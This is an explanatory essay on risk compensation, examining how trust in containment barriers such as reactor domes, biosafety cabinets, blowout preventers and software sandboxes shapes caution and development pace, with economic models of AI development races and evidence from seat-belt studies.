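# How confidence in containment affects caution and the pace of development in high-risk technologies

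## What containment is and how belief in it could change behaviour

Containment is a barrier meant to keep the effects of a failure within a bounded area. Nuclear engineers, microbiologists, oil companies and software developers all depend on some form of it, because failures in their work can do harm far from where they start. A barrier reduces danger directly by stopping what would otherwise escape. It may also change the danger indirectly, because people who trust it may behave differently than they would without it. A regulator may license a plant closer to a city, an operator may run the plant harder, and a maintenance crew may put off an inspection. If these responses are large enough, they cancel the safety the barrier added, but if they are small, people can do more useful work at less risk.

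### Barriers in four fields

*Containment structure*, a short reference entry from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes the barrier in a nuclear power plant as a gas-tight shell around the reactor, usually a dome of steel-reinforced concrete. The shell confines radioactive fission products that an accident might otherwise release to the atmosphere.

In a microbiology laboratory, workers handle dangerous organisms inside a ventilated cabinet, and the room and building around it form a second enclosure. Biosafety specialists call the cabinet a primary barrier and the building a secondary one, as in the biosafety association ABSA's *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*. Laboratories grade the whole arrangement by biosafety level (BSL), from BSL-1, where people work on an open bench with microbes that do not consistently make healthy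 adults ill, to BSL-4, which is for the most dangerous agents. *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), is advice rather than regulation and is based on a risk assessment of each protocol, so the amount of containment depends on someone's judgement of the danger.

A blowout preventer is a stack of seals and steel rams that sits on an offshore well's wellhead at the seabed. Heavy drilling mud and cement normally hold back the oil and gas in the rock. If the mud and cement fail, the crew can close the preventer around the drill pipe or, as a last resort, drive two blades through the pipe and seal the hole. The preventer under the Deepwater Horizon rig was 57 feet tall and weighed about 400 tons, according to the US National Academies' *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012). It did not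 stop the blowout of the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico on April 20, 2010, which killed 11 workers and released nearly 5 million barrels of oil.

In computing, the equivalent is a sandbox, a software testing environment that is supposed to have no route to outside systems. For example, an analyst might open a suspicious email attachment on a virtual machine with no network connection. AI developers use sandboxes to test what their models can do.

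### Several barriers in a row

Designers of hazardous facilities rarely trust a single barrier. Defence in depth means placing several barriers in series, each meant to work if the others fail. In *defense in depth*, Thomas Wellock, the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces the civilian use of the phrase to a 1965 letter to Congress from Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016) acknowledge in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*, a study for the NRC, that engineers have not always used the phrase consistently since.

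Defence in depth usually has five levels, which an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) set out in *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996). Cautious design and good construction prevent abnormal operation. Control and protection systems catch the deviations that still occur. Engineered safety features deal with the accidents that the designers planned for, and accident management limits more severe ones. If a large amount of radioactive material still escapes, off-site emergency response reduces the harm. The IAEA kept the five levels in *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024).

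All of this depends on the barriers being independent, meaning that whatever defeats one does not also defeat the next. Suppose two barriers each fail once in 100 accidents. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000. Now suppose that one accident in 1,000 comes from an earthquake that wrecks both. The pair then fails about 11 times in 10,000, although each barrier alone fails only slightly more often than before. IAEA advisers list fire, flooding and earthquakes as hazards that can both cause an accident and disable the means of coping with it. The Deepwater Horizon had a similar weakness. Seven minutes after the fire began, the crew tried to trigger the emergency disconnect, which should have closed the cutting blades and released the rig from the well. The National Academies conclude that the attempt appears to have failed because the explosion or fire had already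 destroyed the communication cables.

Extra layers could also tempt an operator with four sound levels of defence to put off repairing the fifth. The IAEA group explicitly ruled this out, saying that having several elements does not justify continued operation when one is missing.

### Actual and perceived safety

Actual safety is how likely a barrier is to hold, and perceived safety is how likely the people in charge think it is to hold. They act on perceived safety, but the harm depends on both actual safety and what they do.

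Offshore drilling shows the gap between trust in containment and how well it works. In 2002 the consultants West Engineering Services reviewed, for the federal offshore regulator, whether blowout preventers could cut the pipe their rigs were using. Rig operators had tested seven preventers in a workshop, and five had cut the pipe and sealed. When West accounted for the higher pressure of real operation, three of six would have succeeded. The samples are tiny, and West did not examine the harder task of sealing against a large pressure difference, so the odds in a real blowout may have been worse. Yet the National Academies, which describe the study, found "misplaced trust" in the preventer among responsible officials and many industry leaders, who regarded it as fail-safe.

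A single figure for actual safety can mislead, because a barrier is strong only against certain events. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, explains in *Nuclear Plant Containment Failure* that a reactor building has a design pressure, and that owners seeking a licence had to show by calculation that peak pressure would stay below this limit in a set of postulated accidents. The calculation doesn't cover accidents outside that set. Operators in many industries therefore write a safety case, an argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, so that readers can check the grounds for believing it safe.

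Perceived safety can also rise without any change in actual safety. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) found that volunteers took more risk in a laboratory task when their eye tracker was mounted on a helmet instead of a baseball cap, although the helmet could not make the task any safer.

Precaution and development pace also need to be distinguished from each other. A precaution is any step that lowers risk at the expense of money, time or output, such as distance, testing, monitoring, smaller scale or delay. Development pace is how fast a technology grows in number, size, power or capability. An industry can double its output and test each unit more thoroughly than before, so rapid growth alone does not prove carelessness. Delay and small scale are precautions that slow growth by definition, so testing, distance and monitoring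 are better indicators of caution.

### How the pieces add up to harm

The harm that a contained technology can be expected to do outside its barrier is the product of four quantities:

**expected harm = amount of activity × chance of an accident per unit of activity × chance the barrier fails given an accident × loss if it fails**

"Accident" here means the event that tests the barrier. If the barrier holds, people outside have had a near miss, an event that could have harmed them without luck or a last barrier. The formula is an accounting identity, so it is true whatever people believe or do. It shows how much a change in one quantity can offset a change in another.

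An industry of 100 plants might install a barrier ten times better than the old one and, encouraged, grow fivefold and build plants whose failures cost twice as much.

| | Old barrier | New barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Plants operating for a year | 100 | 500 |
| Chance of an accident per plant-year | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance the barrier fails given an accident | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| Loss if it fails | $50 million | $100 million |
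| Expected harm per year | $5 million | $5 million |

The fivefold and twofold increases together cancel the tenfold gain. Society now has five times as many plants for the same total expected harm, so the expected harm per plant has fallen from $50,000 a year to $10,000. Whether this is a bad bargain depends on what the plants are worth. Accidents behind the barrier have risen from one a year to five, while barrier failures have fallen from one every ten years to one every twenty, though each failure now costs twice as much. An observer who counted only barrier failures would think for a long time that the industry was getting safer.

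In real cases, one quantity in the table can affect another. West's second study, in 2004, noted that deeper drilling had brought stronger and heavier pipe, which a given ram was less able to cut. Growth in the activity had therefore made the barrier less effective, though the barrier itself was unchanged. The identity also leaves out harm on the near side of the barrier. The National Academies judged that working blades would probably not have saved the men on the Deepwater Horizon, because oil and gas had already passed above the preventer by the time the automatic or emergency systems could have triggered the blades.

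### Three effects of belief

Belief in a barrier can raise these quantities by three routes, which differ in who acts and why.

| Effect | Who acts | On what belief | What tends to rise | Trace in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission effect | Regulators, funders, colleagues | The barrier makes the work acceptable | Activity; also loss, if plants are larger or nearer to people | Licences, votes or looser rules that give the barrier as the reason |
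| Risk compensation | The people doing the work | The barrier makes a risky choice less costly | Activity, accident chance, loss | The same actor goes faster, bigger or with thinner margins after the barrier arrives |
| Complacency | Operators, maintainers, inspectors | Nothing has gone wrong, so the barrier must be sound | Chance that the barrier fails | Fewer tests, unanswered warnings, lasting faults |

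The permission effect can occur even when nobody is careless and outsiders have studied the barrier closely and judged it correctly. Seaborg's letter is the type of document in which the effect would appear, since he offered Congress multiple safeguards and the containment of fission products as grounds for confidence. On its own, though, the letter shows only that he made the argument, and evidence from the decision-makers would be needed to show that it changed a decision.

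Risk compensation is a choice by the people whom the barrier protects or serves. In a lecture to injury-prevention specialists, Hedlund described the hypothesis that people "use up" added safety through riskier actions, and said they might use up a small part of it, all of it, or more than all. Psychologists have sometimes confused this with risk homeostasis, a proposed mechanism in which each person tries to keep perceived risk at a preferred level. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn but risk compensation is at best partial* distinguishes the two. Compensation concerns behaviours with opposite effects on the real odds of harm, while homeostasis is one possible explanation for why people behave that way. Evidence of compensation can therefore be sound even if risk homeostasis does not occur.

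Complacency differs from compensation, in which people give up some caution in return for a benefit. Complacent people pay less attention to the hazard or the barrier because nothing has gone wrong, and they may gain little from the change and may not notice it.

The Macondo blowout shows how hard it can be to tell complacency from compensation in an actual accident. In the month before it, the crew pulled 48 pipe joints through a closed seal in the blowout preventer. This often leaves such a seal unable to close properly, yet apparently nobody tested it afterwards, which resembles complacency. The rig also lacked instruments to report the position of the preventer's rams or the state of its batteries, but the design had never included them, so their absence does not reflect a decline in attention. The crew also replaced heavy mud with seawater although repeated pressure tests had not shown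 the cement to be sound. They might have done so because they had the preventer to fall back on, which would be compensation. However, the National Academies report that the team mistakenly believed the cement had passed, which makes the step a mistake about the cement rather than a gamble on the preventer.

### The rival explanation

Containment may speed up work because it makes the work less dangerous. If the industry in the table had grown fivefold without building costlier plants, its expected harm would have fallen by half while its output quintupled. Regulators who allowed such growth would have made a good decision, and the faster pace would be the barrier's intended benefit. The permission effect can include such cases, since it covers true beliefs as well as false ones. Showing that confidence did damage therefore requires evidence beyond the fact that expansion followed a barrier,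 either that people believed the barrier was stronger than it was, or that activity, accident rates and losses together grew by more than the barrier improved.

Growth may also come first and lead to stronger containment. The IAEA advisers recount that builders moved from small experimental reactors to progressively larger ones, and that the larger stock of radioactive material prompted additional safety measures. A historian who finds strong containment alongside rapid growth cannot tell from that alone whether people expanded because they trusted the containment or added containment because they were expanding.

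Demand, money and rivalry make it even harder to tell how much confidence in containment affects the pace of development. A high oil price or a race with another country can speed up a technology whatever its engineers think of the barrier, and a rich company can afford both better containment and faster expansion in the same year. There is seldom an otherwise identical industry without the barrier to use as a comparison.

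If confidence in a barrier sets the pace of work, a credible warning about the barrier should slow the work, so responses to warnings offer a partial test. West's two studies were such warnings, and the National Academies found that neither the industry nor the regulator appears to have responded appropriately to the record of earlier failures. Trust in the preventer may have survived the warnings, or the oil may have been valuable enough that drilling would have gone ahead with much less trust. Conduct alone is consistent with both explanations. Documents in which people gave their reasons at the time help somewhat, though an official can cite a barrier to justify a decision already made for other reasons. Better evidence comes from comparing people who receive a protection with similar people who do not, when the reason only some receive it is unrelated to their appetite for risk.

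## When added safety is spent on speed: the models

Since Peltzman's 1975 study of car safety, economists have argued about how much of a safety gain people cancel out by taking more risk. In simple models, even a well-informed actor who would lose everything in an accident may respond to better safety by taking so much more risk that an accident becomes more likely than before. The same models show when this does not happen.

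### One actor and one choice

The economist Philip Trammell built a model with a single decision-maker. His main example is a company developing AI that might cause a catastrophe, but the algebra applies to any technology with one very bad outcome. People outside the company first do some amount of safety work, S. The company sees S and then chooses C, which represents how capable to make its system and how widely to deploy it. The system then either causes a catastrophe or is safe, and Trammell calls the safe outcome survival.

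The chance of survival is exp(−C/S). It equals 1 when C is zero and falls as C rises, but it falls more slowly when S is large. The company's utility is zero after a catastrophe and C + k otherwise, where k is the value of life without the technology. If k is positive, the company would rather do without the technology than suffer the catastrophe. The company therefore picks C to maximise

**expected utility = exp(−C/S) × (C + k)**

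A small increase in C raises the payoff from survival by a proportion of 1/(C + k) for each unit of C, and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion of 1/S. The company should keep increasing C as long as the first proportion is larger. The two are equal when C + k = S, so the best choice is C = S − k. If S is smaller than k, even the first step costs more than it brings, and the company leaves the technology alone. For any S above k, putting C = S − k into the survival formula gives

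**chance of survival = exp(−1 + k/S)**

As S grows, k/S shrinks and survival falls towards exp(−1), or about 0.37.

When k = 1, the company builds nothing at S = 1, so survival is certain. At S = 2 it chooses C = 1 and survival is 0.61. At S = 4 it chooses C = 3 and survival falls to 0.47. If the company had kept C at 1 while safety work doubled from 2 to 4, survival would have risen to 0.78. Tripling C more than cancelled that gain.

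The company in this example is not careless or mistaken, and it shares fully in the loss. It accepts more danger because safety work has made the technology worth it. Its expected utility rises from 1 at S = 1 to 1.21 at S = 2 and 1.89 at S = 4. But someone who gains nothing from the technology and would die in the catastrophe was better off at S = 1, when nobody built it. If the decision-maker is a regulator rather than a company, the move from C = 0 to C = 1 is a permission effect.

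The result depends on k. If k is zero, the company doubles C whenever S doubles, and the chance of survival stays at 0.37 regardless of how much safety work is done. If k is negative, the company thinks life without the technology is worse than the catastrophe, so it takes large risks from the start and safety work helps. At k = −1, the chance of survival rises from 0.14 at S = 1 to 0.29 at S = 4. Trammell considers a positive k more typical.

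He explains the result by comparing the company to a shopper with a fixed budget for carrots and potatoes. When carrots get cheaper, the shopper buys more of them, and if she regards carrots and potatoes as substitutes, she also buys fewer potatoes. For the company, capability corresponds to carrots and survival to potatoes. More safety work acts like a drop in the price of carrots, because it lets the company have more capability at the same risk. When k is positive, capability and survival are partial substitutes, so the company ends up with a lower chance of survival than before.

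### A ceiling on useful capability

So far the company can always gain by increasing C. This is the least realistic part of the model, and changing it reverses the result at high levels of safety. Suppose C cannot go above 3, because nothing beyond that point is worth having or the company cannot build it.

| Safety work S (k = 1) | C chosen, no ceiling | Survival | C chosen, ceiling of 3 | Survival |
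|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.41 | 3 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 19 | 0.39 | 3 | 0.86 |

The ceiling on speed makes no difference up to S = 4. Beyond that, the company cannot go any faster, so further safety work raises survival and the curve is U-shaped. Survival returns to its S = 2 level of 0.61 only at S = 6, so safety work has to triple to offset the danger added by the faster pace.

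Trammell illustrates the U with aeroplanes. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Early safety improvements led to more crashes because they made flying worthwhile. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further safety work greatly reduced the chance of a crash on each flight. People offset little of this gain by flying more recklessly, because reckless flying offers passengers little beyond a slightly cheaper ticket and a few minutes saved on the safety video. The example fits the curve only loosely, since the falling side of the U concerns the total number of crashes and the rising side concerns crashes per flight. In the accounting identity for expected harm, growth in activity dominates at first, and the falling accident rate dominates later.

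How much people compensate for added safety depends mainly on the gap between what they do now and what they would do if safety were no concern. Trammell suggests that this gap is large for heroin. Heroin causes fewer deaths than alcohol, mainly because its danger deters people from using it. If it were as safe as alcohol, more people might take it than now drink, and it might eventually kill more people. He offers the same explanation for why racing drivers seem to compensate more than ordinary motorists. Driving slightly faster may win a race, but it saves a commuter only a minute or two.

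A sharp ceiling is a simplification. The benefits of going further usually taper off gradually, so there is almost always some room for compensation. Trammell would expect a 1 percent improvement in aircraft safety to have some effect on pilots' carelessness or on miles flown, but not to make pilots 1 percent more careless.

### Trusting the barrier too much

So far, the company has judged S correctly. Suppose instead that it believes S is twice its true value, so it chooses C = 2S − k. With k = 1 and a true S of 2, it picks C = 3 instead of 1. It expects a survival chance of exp(−3/4), or 0.47, but the real chance is exp(−3/2), or 0.22.

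The probability of survival has therefore fallen from 0.61 to 0.22. The company knowingly accepted a drop to 0.47 because the extra capability seemed worth it, and the rest of the fall comes from the error in its estimate of S. A useless barrier that persuades everyone that safety has doubled would have exactly this effect. The same error is worse at S = 1. A company that judged S correctly would have built nothing, while the overconfident one chooses C = 1 and survives with probability 0.37.

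The ceiling on C limits this damage too. At S = 10, with C capped at 3, the overconfident company and the accurate one both choose 3, and each survives with probability 0.74. False confidence is dangerous when an actor is holding back out of caution, but it changes little when the actor is already doing as much as the technology allows.

Trammell distinguishes misjudging the level of safety from misjudging improvements to it. A company that overrates every level of safety by the same factor takes too much risk, but whether more safety work helps or hurts still depends only on k. If the company overrates improvements, so that doubling the safety work seems to give more than double the protection, it responds too strongly and compensation grows, while underrating them shrinks compensation. Trammell therefore suggests that, other things equal, safety researchers should prefer measures that work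 better than people think.

### Which assumptions matter

The order of events matters a great deal. In Trammell's model, outsiders do their safety work first and the company then responds. If the company had to choose C before the safety work was done, extra safety work could only help. Real cases fall between the two, because people take time to notice that something has become safer and to change what they build. Accidents are rarer during that lag, and a researcher who looks for compensation soon after a safety measure is introduced may miss it.

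The results are similar when the formula for survival is 1 − C²/S instead of exp(−C/S), a change that makes small amounts of capability almost harmless. With k = 0, the company again cancels the whole gain, and survival stays at two thirds. With k = 1, safety work still backfires, but mildly, with survival falling from 0.80 at S = 5 to 0.75 at S = 16 and 0.73 at S = 33.

Both formulas assume that safety work helps most when the technology is powerful. Some measures instead make a modest version much safer but do little for a powerful one, which makes staying with the modest version more attractive. Trammell recommends looking for safety work of this kind, or combining safety work with a cap on C.

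He also leaves out the company's own safety work. If outsiders do more of this work, the company may do less and keep the savings, an effect economists call crowding out. This would further reduce the benefit of outside help, even if C stayed the same.

Trammell thinks compensation is usually only partial, and he does not claim to know how large it is for AI. Safety work can reduce the chance of survival only if the actor would rather go without the technology than suffer a disaster, and is already holding back a lot. One objection to applying the model to AI is that developers are not holding back much, in which case safety work is simply good. Trammell agreed that developers were showing little restraint when he wrote, but thought this could change if AI came to offer much larger benefits and risks.

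### When rivals are racing

Rivalry gives an actor another reason to respond to added safety by moving faster, because a competitor may finish first. Much of the work on AI races follows Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), which showed how the value of finishing first can weaken the incentive to be safe.

Robert Trager and four colleagues examined safety improvements in their safety-performance tradeoff model, described in a 2022 working paper. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version with Trager, explains the model with a curve showing the highest performance a company can reach at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough moves the curve outwards, so a company that kept its performance the same would be safer. But the company can instead give up some of the added safety for performance that helps it beat its rivals. When all the companies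 do this, they can erase the entire benefit of the breakthrough.

Companies stop trading safety for speed at the performance boundary, the level at which more performance becomes prohibitively expensive. This boundary plays the same role as Trammell's ceiling. Companies at the boundary cannot turn safety into speed, so any safety improvement reduces risk. Companies well below it may respond to small improvements by going faster until they reach the boundary, and only then does total safety begin to rise. A modest breakthrough may therefore add no safety when a large one would add a lot. Safety research reduces risk most reliably when companies care little about safety, because such companies are already at the boundary.

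Modeling Cooperation notes that a safety breakthrough might encourage researchers to develop techniques that raise the highest attainable performance. Companies already at the limit would then offset some of the added safety by increasing performance, though probably less than companies that had been holding back.

Total risk can even rise in this model, but only if the improvement works at every level of performance and the rule that decides who wins the race takes a particular mathematical form. Modeling Cooperation considers both conditions restrictive and calls the outcome "highly unlikely to apply in practice".

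This seems to contradict Trammell, for whom a net increase in risk is the normal result when an actor is far below the ceiling. Much of the disagreement comes from the first condition. In Trammell's formula, doubling S allows the company to double C at the same risk however large C already is, so his safety work applies at every level. But many physical barriers have a fixed limit, such as the design pressure of a reactor building. Both models imply that people should compensate less for a barrier with a fixed limit than for a method that works at any scale, as long as they know and respect the limit. The offshore industry's move to heavier drill pipe shows that they may not.

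In a related model from *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), rivals buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Performance grows with the computing spent on it, raised to a power β. Safety is measured as the odds that a player does not cause a disaster. It grows with the computing spent on it, raised to a power α, but is divided by performance raised to a power θ, so a large θ means that safety gets much harder as systems improve. Doubling both kinds of spending multiplies a player's safety by 2 to the power α − θβ. With α and β both at one half, safety falls by about 29 percent if θ is 2 and rises by about 19 percent if θ is one half. Between identical rivals, cheaper computing therefore makes a disaster more likely when θ is greater than α/β, and less likely when it is smaller.

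This model represents perceived safety as a belief about how much spending it takes to prevent a disaster. Jensen and colleagues call a player cautious if it believes that a lot of spending is needed. A government subsidy to a player that is much more cautious than its rivals usually reduces the overall danger, but a subsidy to one that is only somewhat more cautious often increases it. A large enough subsidy to any single player makes the race very safe, because its rivals can no longer compete and the subsidised player can concentrate on safety.

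### When a safety gain makes the race more dangerous

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft marked as preliminary, models two hostile states racing to deploy a technology that could harm both. Each state has a knowledge level from 1 to 3 and some chance of moving up in each period. It can wait or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. At level 2, it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The more powerful version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster. At level 3, the technology is completely safe, so a state that waits may be able to win without risk.

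A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers it by e, which the researchers call enmity. They keep e below 1, so both states would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster. They then vary the risk of deploying the most powerful version and look at equilibria, which are combinations of strategies in which neither state would gain by changing only its own strategy. When there are several equilibria, they use the safest.

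In their example with e = 0.3, one state starts ahead of the other. If the most powerful version carries a disaster risk above about 20 percent per attempt, both states hold back, and if the laggard catches up, they deploy only the weaker version. Between about 17 and 20 percent, the laggard still waits but the leader deploys the weaker version, and if the laggard catches up, both deploy the most powerful one. Below about 17 percent, both deploy their most powerful version immediately. Reducing the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore turn a cautious race into a reckless one. Reducing it further, from 16 percent towards 5, would make the race safer again, because both states would already be deploying their riskiest version.

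*Safety Not Guaranteed* reports in its abstract that when competitors are not yet using the riskiest technologies, risk compensation weakens or reverses the benefit of making those technologies safer. More enmity between competitors never makes the race safer, but it makes safety research more likely to help. States that badly want to win already deploy their most powerful technology, so there is less caution for the research to erode. A friendlier race is safer to begin with, and a partial safety improvement can do more harm there.

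A net increase in risk is unusual in the safety-performance tradeoff model but occurs over a wide range of parameters in this one, although the two models share three authors. One likely reason for the difference is that the states in this model choose among a few distinct versions rather than adjusting gradually. A slight improvement can lead a state to use a far more dangerous version, and its rival may then follow. Which model fits better depends on the technology. A plant operator can raise output by a few percent, while a government usually either approves a new class of weapon or does not.

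Stafford and colleagues found similar results with more than two racers, with disasters that harm only the state responsible, and with no completely safe final level. They suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share an advance until it is large enough to cut the danger substantially, or work on making less powerful versions of the technology safer so that states choose those instead. They do not conclude that safety research is generally harmful.

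Whether rivalry makes people reckless also depends on what they are competing for. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead gives a large advantage. By contrast, *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes a market in which businesses pay for access to an AI model and bear some of the costs if it is unsafe. They will pay more for a safer model, and competition between them generally leads the provider to invest more in safety. This competition is between customers rather than developers, and the result assumes that no disruptive innovation upsets the market.

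### Speed without confidence

In all these models, actors speed up when the technology becomes safer. They may also move fast when they think it is very unsafe. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI laboratories during a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing laboratories take 18 months to get through this period, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a rule set the same research share for all three to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1 percent chance of catastrophe.

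The laboratories race because arriving earlier gives them a better chance of the commercial prize, not because they feel safe. Each would lose its whole stake in a catastrophe, but it counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates. In the baseline, each laboratory spends 5 percent of its computing power on safety. Forcing all of them to spend 25 percent reduces the chance of catastrophe to 53.6 percent, which is a real improvement but far less than slowing down together would bring.

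Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a published scenario and set the strength of the rivalry so that the laboratories would choose the assumed speed. The numbers therefore illustrate the mechanism without measuring it.

### An experiment with a small race

These models assume that people weigh risks and rewards correctly, which real people may not do. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, who played in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after each round from the fifth on. The player ahead at the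 end won a prize worth £2.

After the race, the winner could suffer a setback and lose all earnings from it. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. A player who lost the race faced no setback. The race differed between groups only in this maximum.

| Maximum setback risk | Participants | Unsafe choices (from round 2) | Setback risk for a winner who chose Unsafe that often |
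|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 6% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 33% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 51% |

Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would be more careful at a maximum of 90 percent than at 60, but the difference was practically nothing, about 0.03 standard deviations. Game theory also gave a reason to expect a change, because in a simplified version of the game, always choosing Unsafe is an equilibrium strategy at a maximum of 60 percent but not at 90.

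People chose Unsafe more often when the maximum was only 10 percent, by about a third of a standard deviation compared with either of the other groups. This is consistent with risk compensation, but it offset very little of the added safety. If the 10 percent group had chosen Unsafe as rarely as the 60 percent group, a typical winner's setback risk would have been 5.6 percent instead of 6.4. The risk in the 60 percent group was 33 percent, so the extra Unsafe choices offset less than one percentage point of what would have been a 28-point reduction. The possible offset was also limited, since nobody could choose Unsafe in more than every round.

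Even this small response is uncertain. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent group after seeing the first results. In that group, 69 percent of members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. Once they accounted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

Participants' attitude to risk did not predict whether they chose Unsafe in the race either. To measure it, the experiment had each participant first pick one of six gambles, ranging from a certain payment to a coin toss between very different amounts.

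The other player's previous move was the strongest predictor of a participant's choice in the main analysis. After a rival chose Unsafe, the odds that a participant would do the same were about 2.4 times as high. This analysis was exploratory, meaning the researchers had not planned it in advance. The statistical model they had planned allows some pairs to be generally less cautious than others. In that model, a rival's Unsafe move raised the odds by only about a third when the participant had just played Safe, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

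Being behind had a less consistent effect. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step that a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter in one version of the analysis. In another version, the effect was smaller and could have been due to chance. After a participant had chosen Unsafe, being ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe choices. The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is therefore weaker than the paper's title suggests.

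Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much safer people would have been alone. The setback also affected only the player who took the risk, whereas a containment failure usually harms people who had no part in the decision.

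## What has been measured: drivers, racing teams and land behind levees

Researchers have measured risk compensation most often among drivers, because car safety rules take effect on known dates and police record road deaths. Drivers face real danger, unlike players in an online race game, but many other things change at the same time as the rules, which makes the rules' effect hard to isolate. Much of the dispute over how far riskier driving offsets the benefits of safety rules comes from this difficulty.

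### Peltzman's estimate and its critics

From the mid-1960s the US government required carmakers to fit seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, padded instrument panels, stronger windscreens and dual brakes. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated how many people would have died without these rules. According to Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, Peltzman used American data from 1947 to 1972 and related the death rate before regulation to income, accident costs, speed, drinking, the number of young drivers and a time trend. He then projected this relationship into the regulated years and found no saving in lives. His most confident conclusion, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate".

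Belts and padding do protect people in a crash, so this result implied that drivers had offset the whole gain. Peltzman also found that deaths had shifted from drivers to pedestrians and that accidents with only property damage had become more common. Both changes would follow if protected drivers drove faster or less carefully, because belts and padding don't protect pedestrians.

This result depends on the projection, however. If deaths without the rules would have risen faster than the old relationship implied, for some reason outside the model, the rules could have saved many lives and still appeared useless. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, contrasted the result with other research that had found that belts and the new designs substantially reduced deaths among people in cars.

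Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, extended the data to 1981 and added variables Peltzman had left out, such as car weight and the share of driving on rural roads and motorways. They found signs of extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far fewer than the lives saved inside cars. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no offset.

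Garbacz reached conclusions on both sides of the dispute. Vrolix reports that in 1991 he studied seat-belt use in New Zealand from 1960 to 1985 and found that belts reduced total road deaths only about half as strongly as they reduced deaths inside cars. He attributed the difference to extra deaths among people outside cars. Since his methods were similar each time, the data and the choice of variables probably explain much of the disagreement between his results. A complete offset looks unlikely on this evidence, but a partial one is hard to rule out.

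### Seat belts and bicycle helmets

Seat-belt laws allow a better comparison because different places adopted them at different times. Britain's law took effect on January 31, 1983. Harvey and Durbin examined monthly counts of deaths and serious injuries there from 1969 to 1984. According to Vrolix's summary of their results, casualties fell by 23 percent among car drivers, while deaths rose by 7.8 percent among pedestrians and 13.4 percent among cyclists. Harvey and Durbin warned that other causes might explain the rises.

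Using data from the 50 American states for 1975 to 1987, Evans and Graham estimated that seat belt laws cut deaths among car occupants by about 8 percent. This was roughly what engineers had predicted, so any offset from less careful driving was probably small. They also found 8.7 percent more pedestrian deaths and 14.3 percent more cyclist deaths in states with secondary enforcement, where police could fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for something else. It is odd that the effect appeared in these states, since weak enforcement should have changed belt use least.

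Vrolix's survey of belt laws covers only research that supports offsetting. Much of the opposing evidence comes from watching how people drive, which avoids inferring behaviour from deaths. Researchers observed drivers in Newfoundland before and after its belt law, using neighbouring Nova Scotia as a comparison. Belt use in Newfoundland rose from 16 to 77 percent, according to Akarinohon's reference article *Risk homeostasis*. Drivers there did not go faster, follow other cars more closely or turn across smaller gaps in traffic.

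In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) analyzed measured seat belt use across the United States, allowing for the possibility that belt use and road danger influence each other. They concluded that belts reduce total deaths, though by less than the federal road safety agency assumed, and found no significant support for the idea that drivers compensate for wearing belts by driving less carefully.

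People did speed up in two smaller trials. Streff and Geller had volunteers drive go-karts with and without a belt, and those who started unbelted drove faster once they buckled up. In the Netherlands, Janssen found that habitual non-wearers drove faster on a 105-kilometre motorway route when he made them wear a belt. In a follow-up, they also tended to drive closer to the car in front. Neither trial contradicts the Newfoundland result outright, because people who wear belts only when made to may be unusually willing to take risks. *Does feeling safe make us more reckless*, a column in ISHN by one of the go-kart researchers, argues that compensation is real but does not cancel the benefit of protection.

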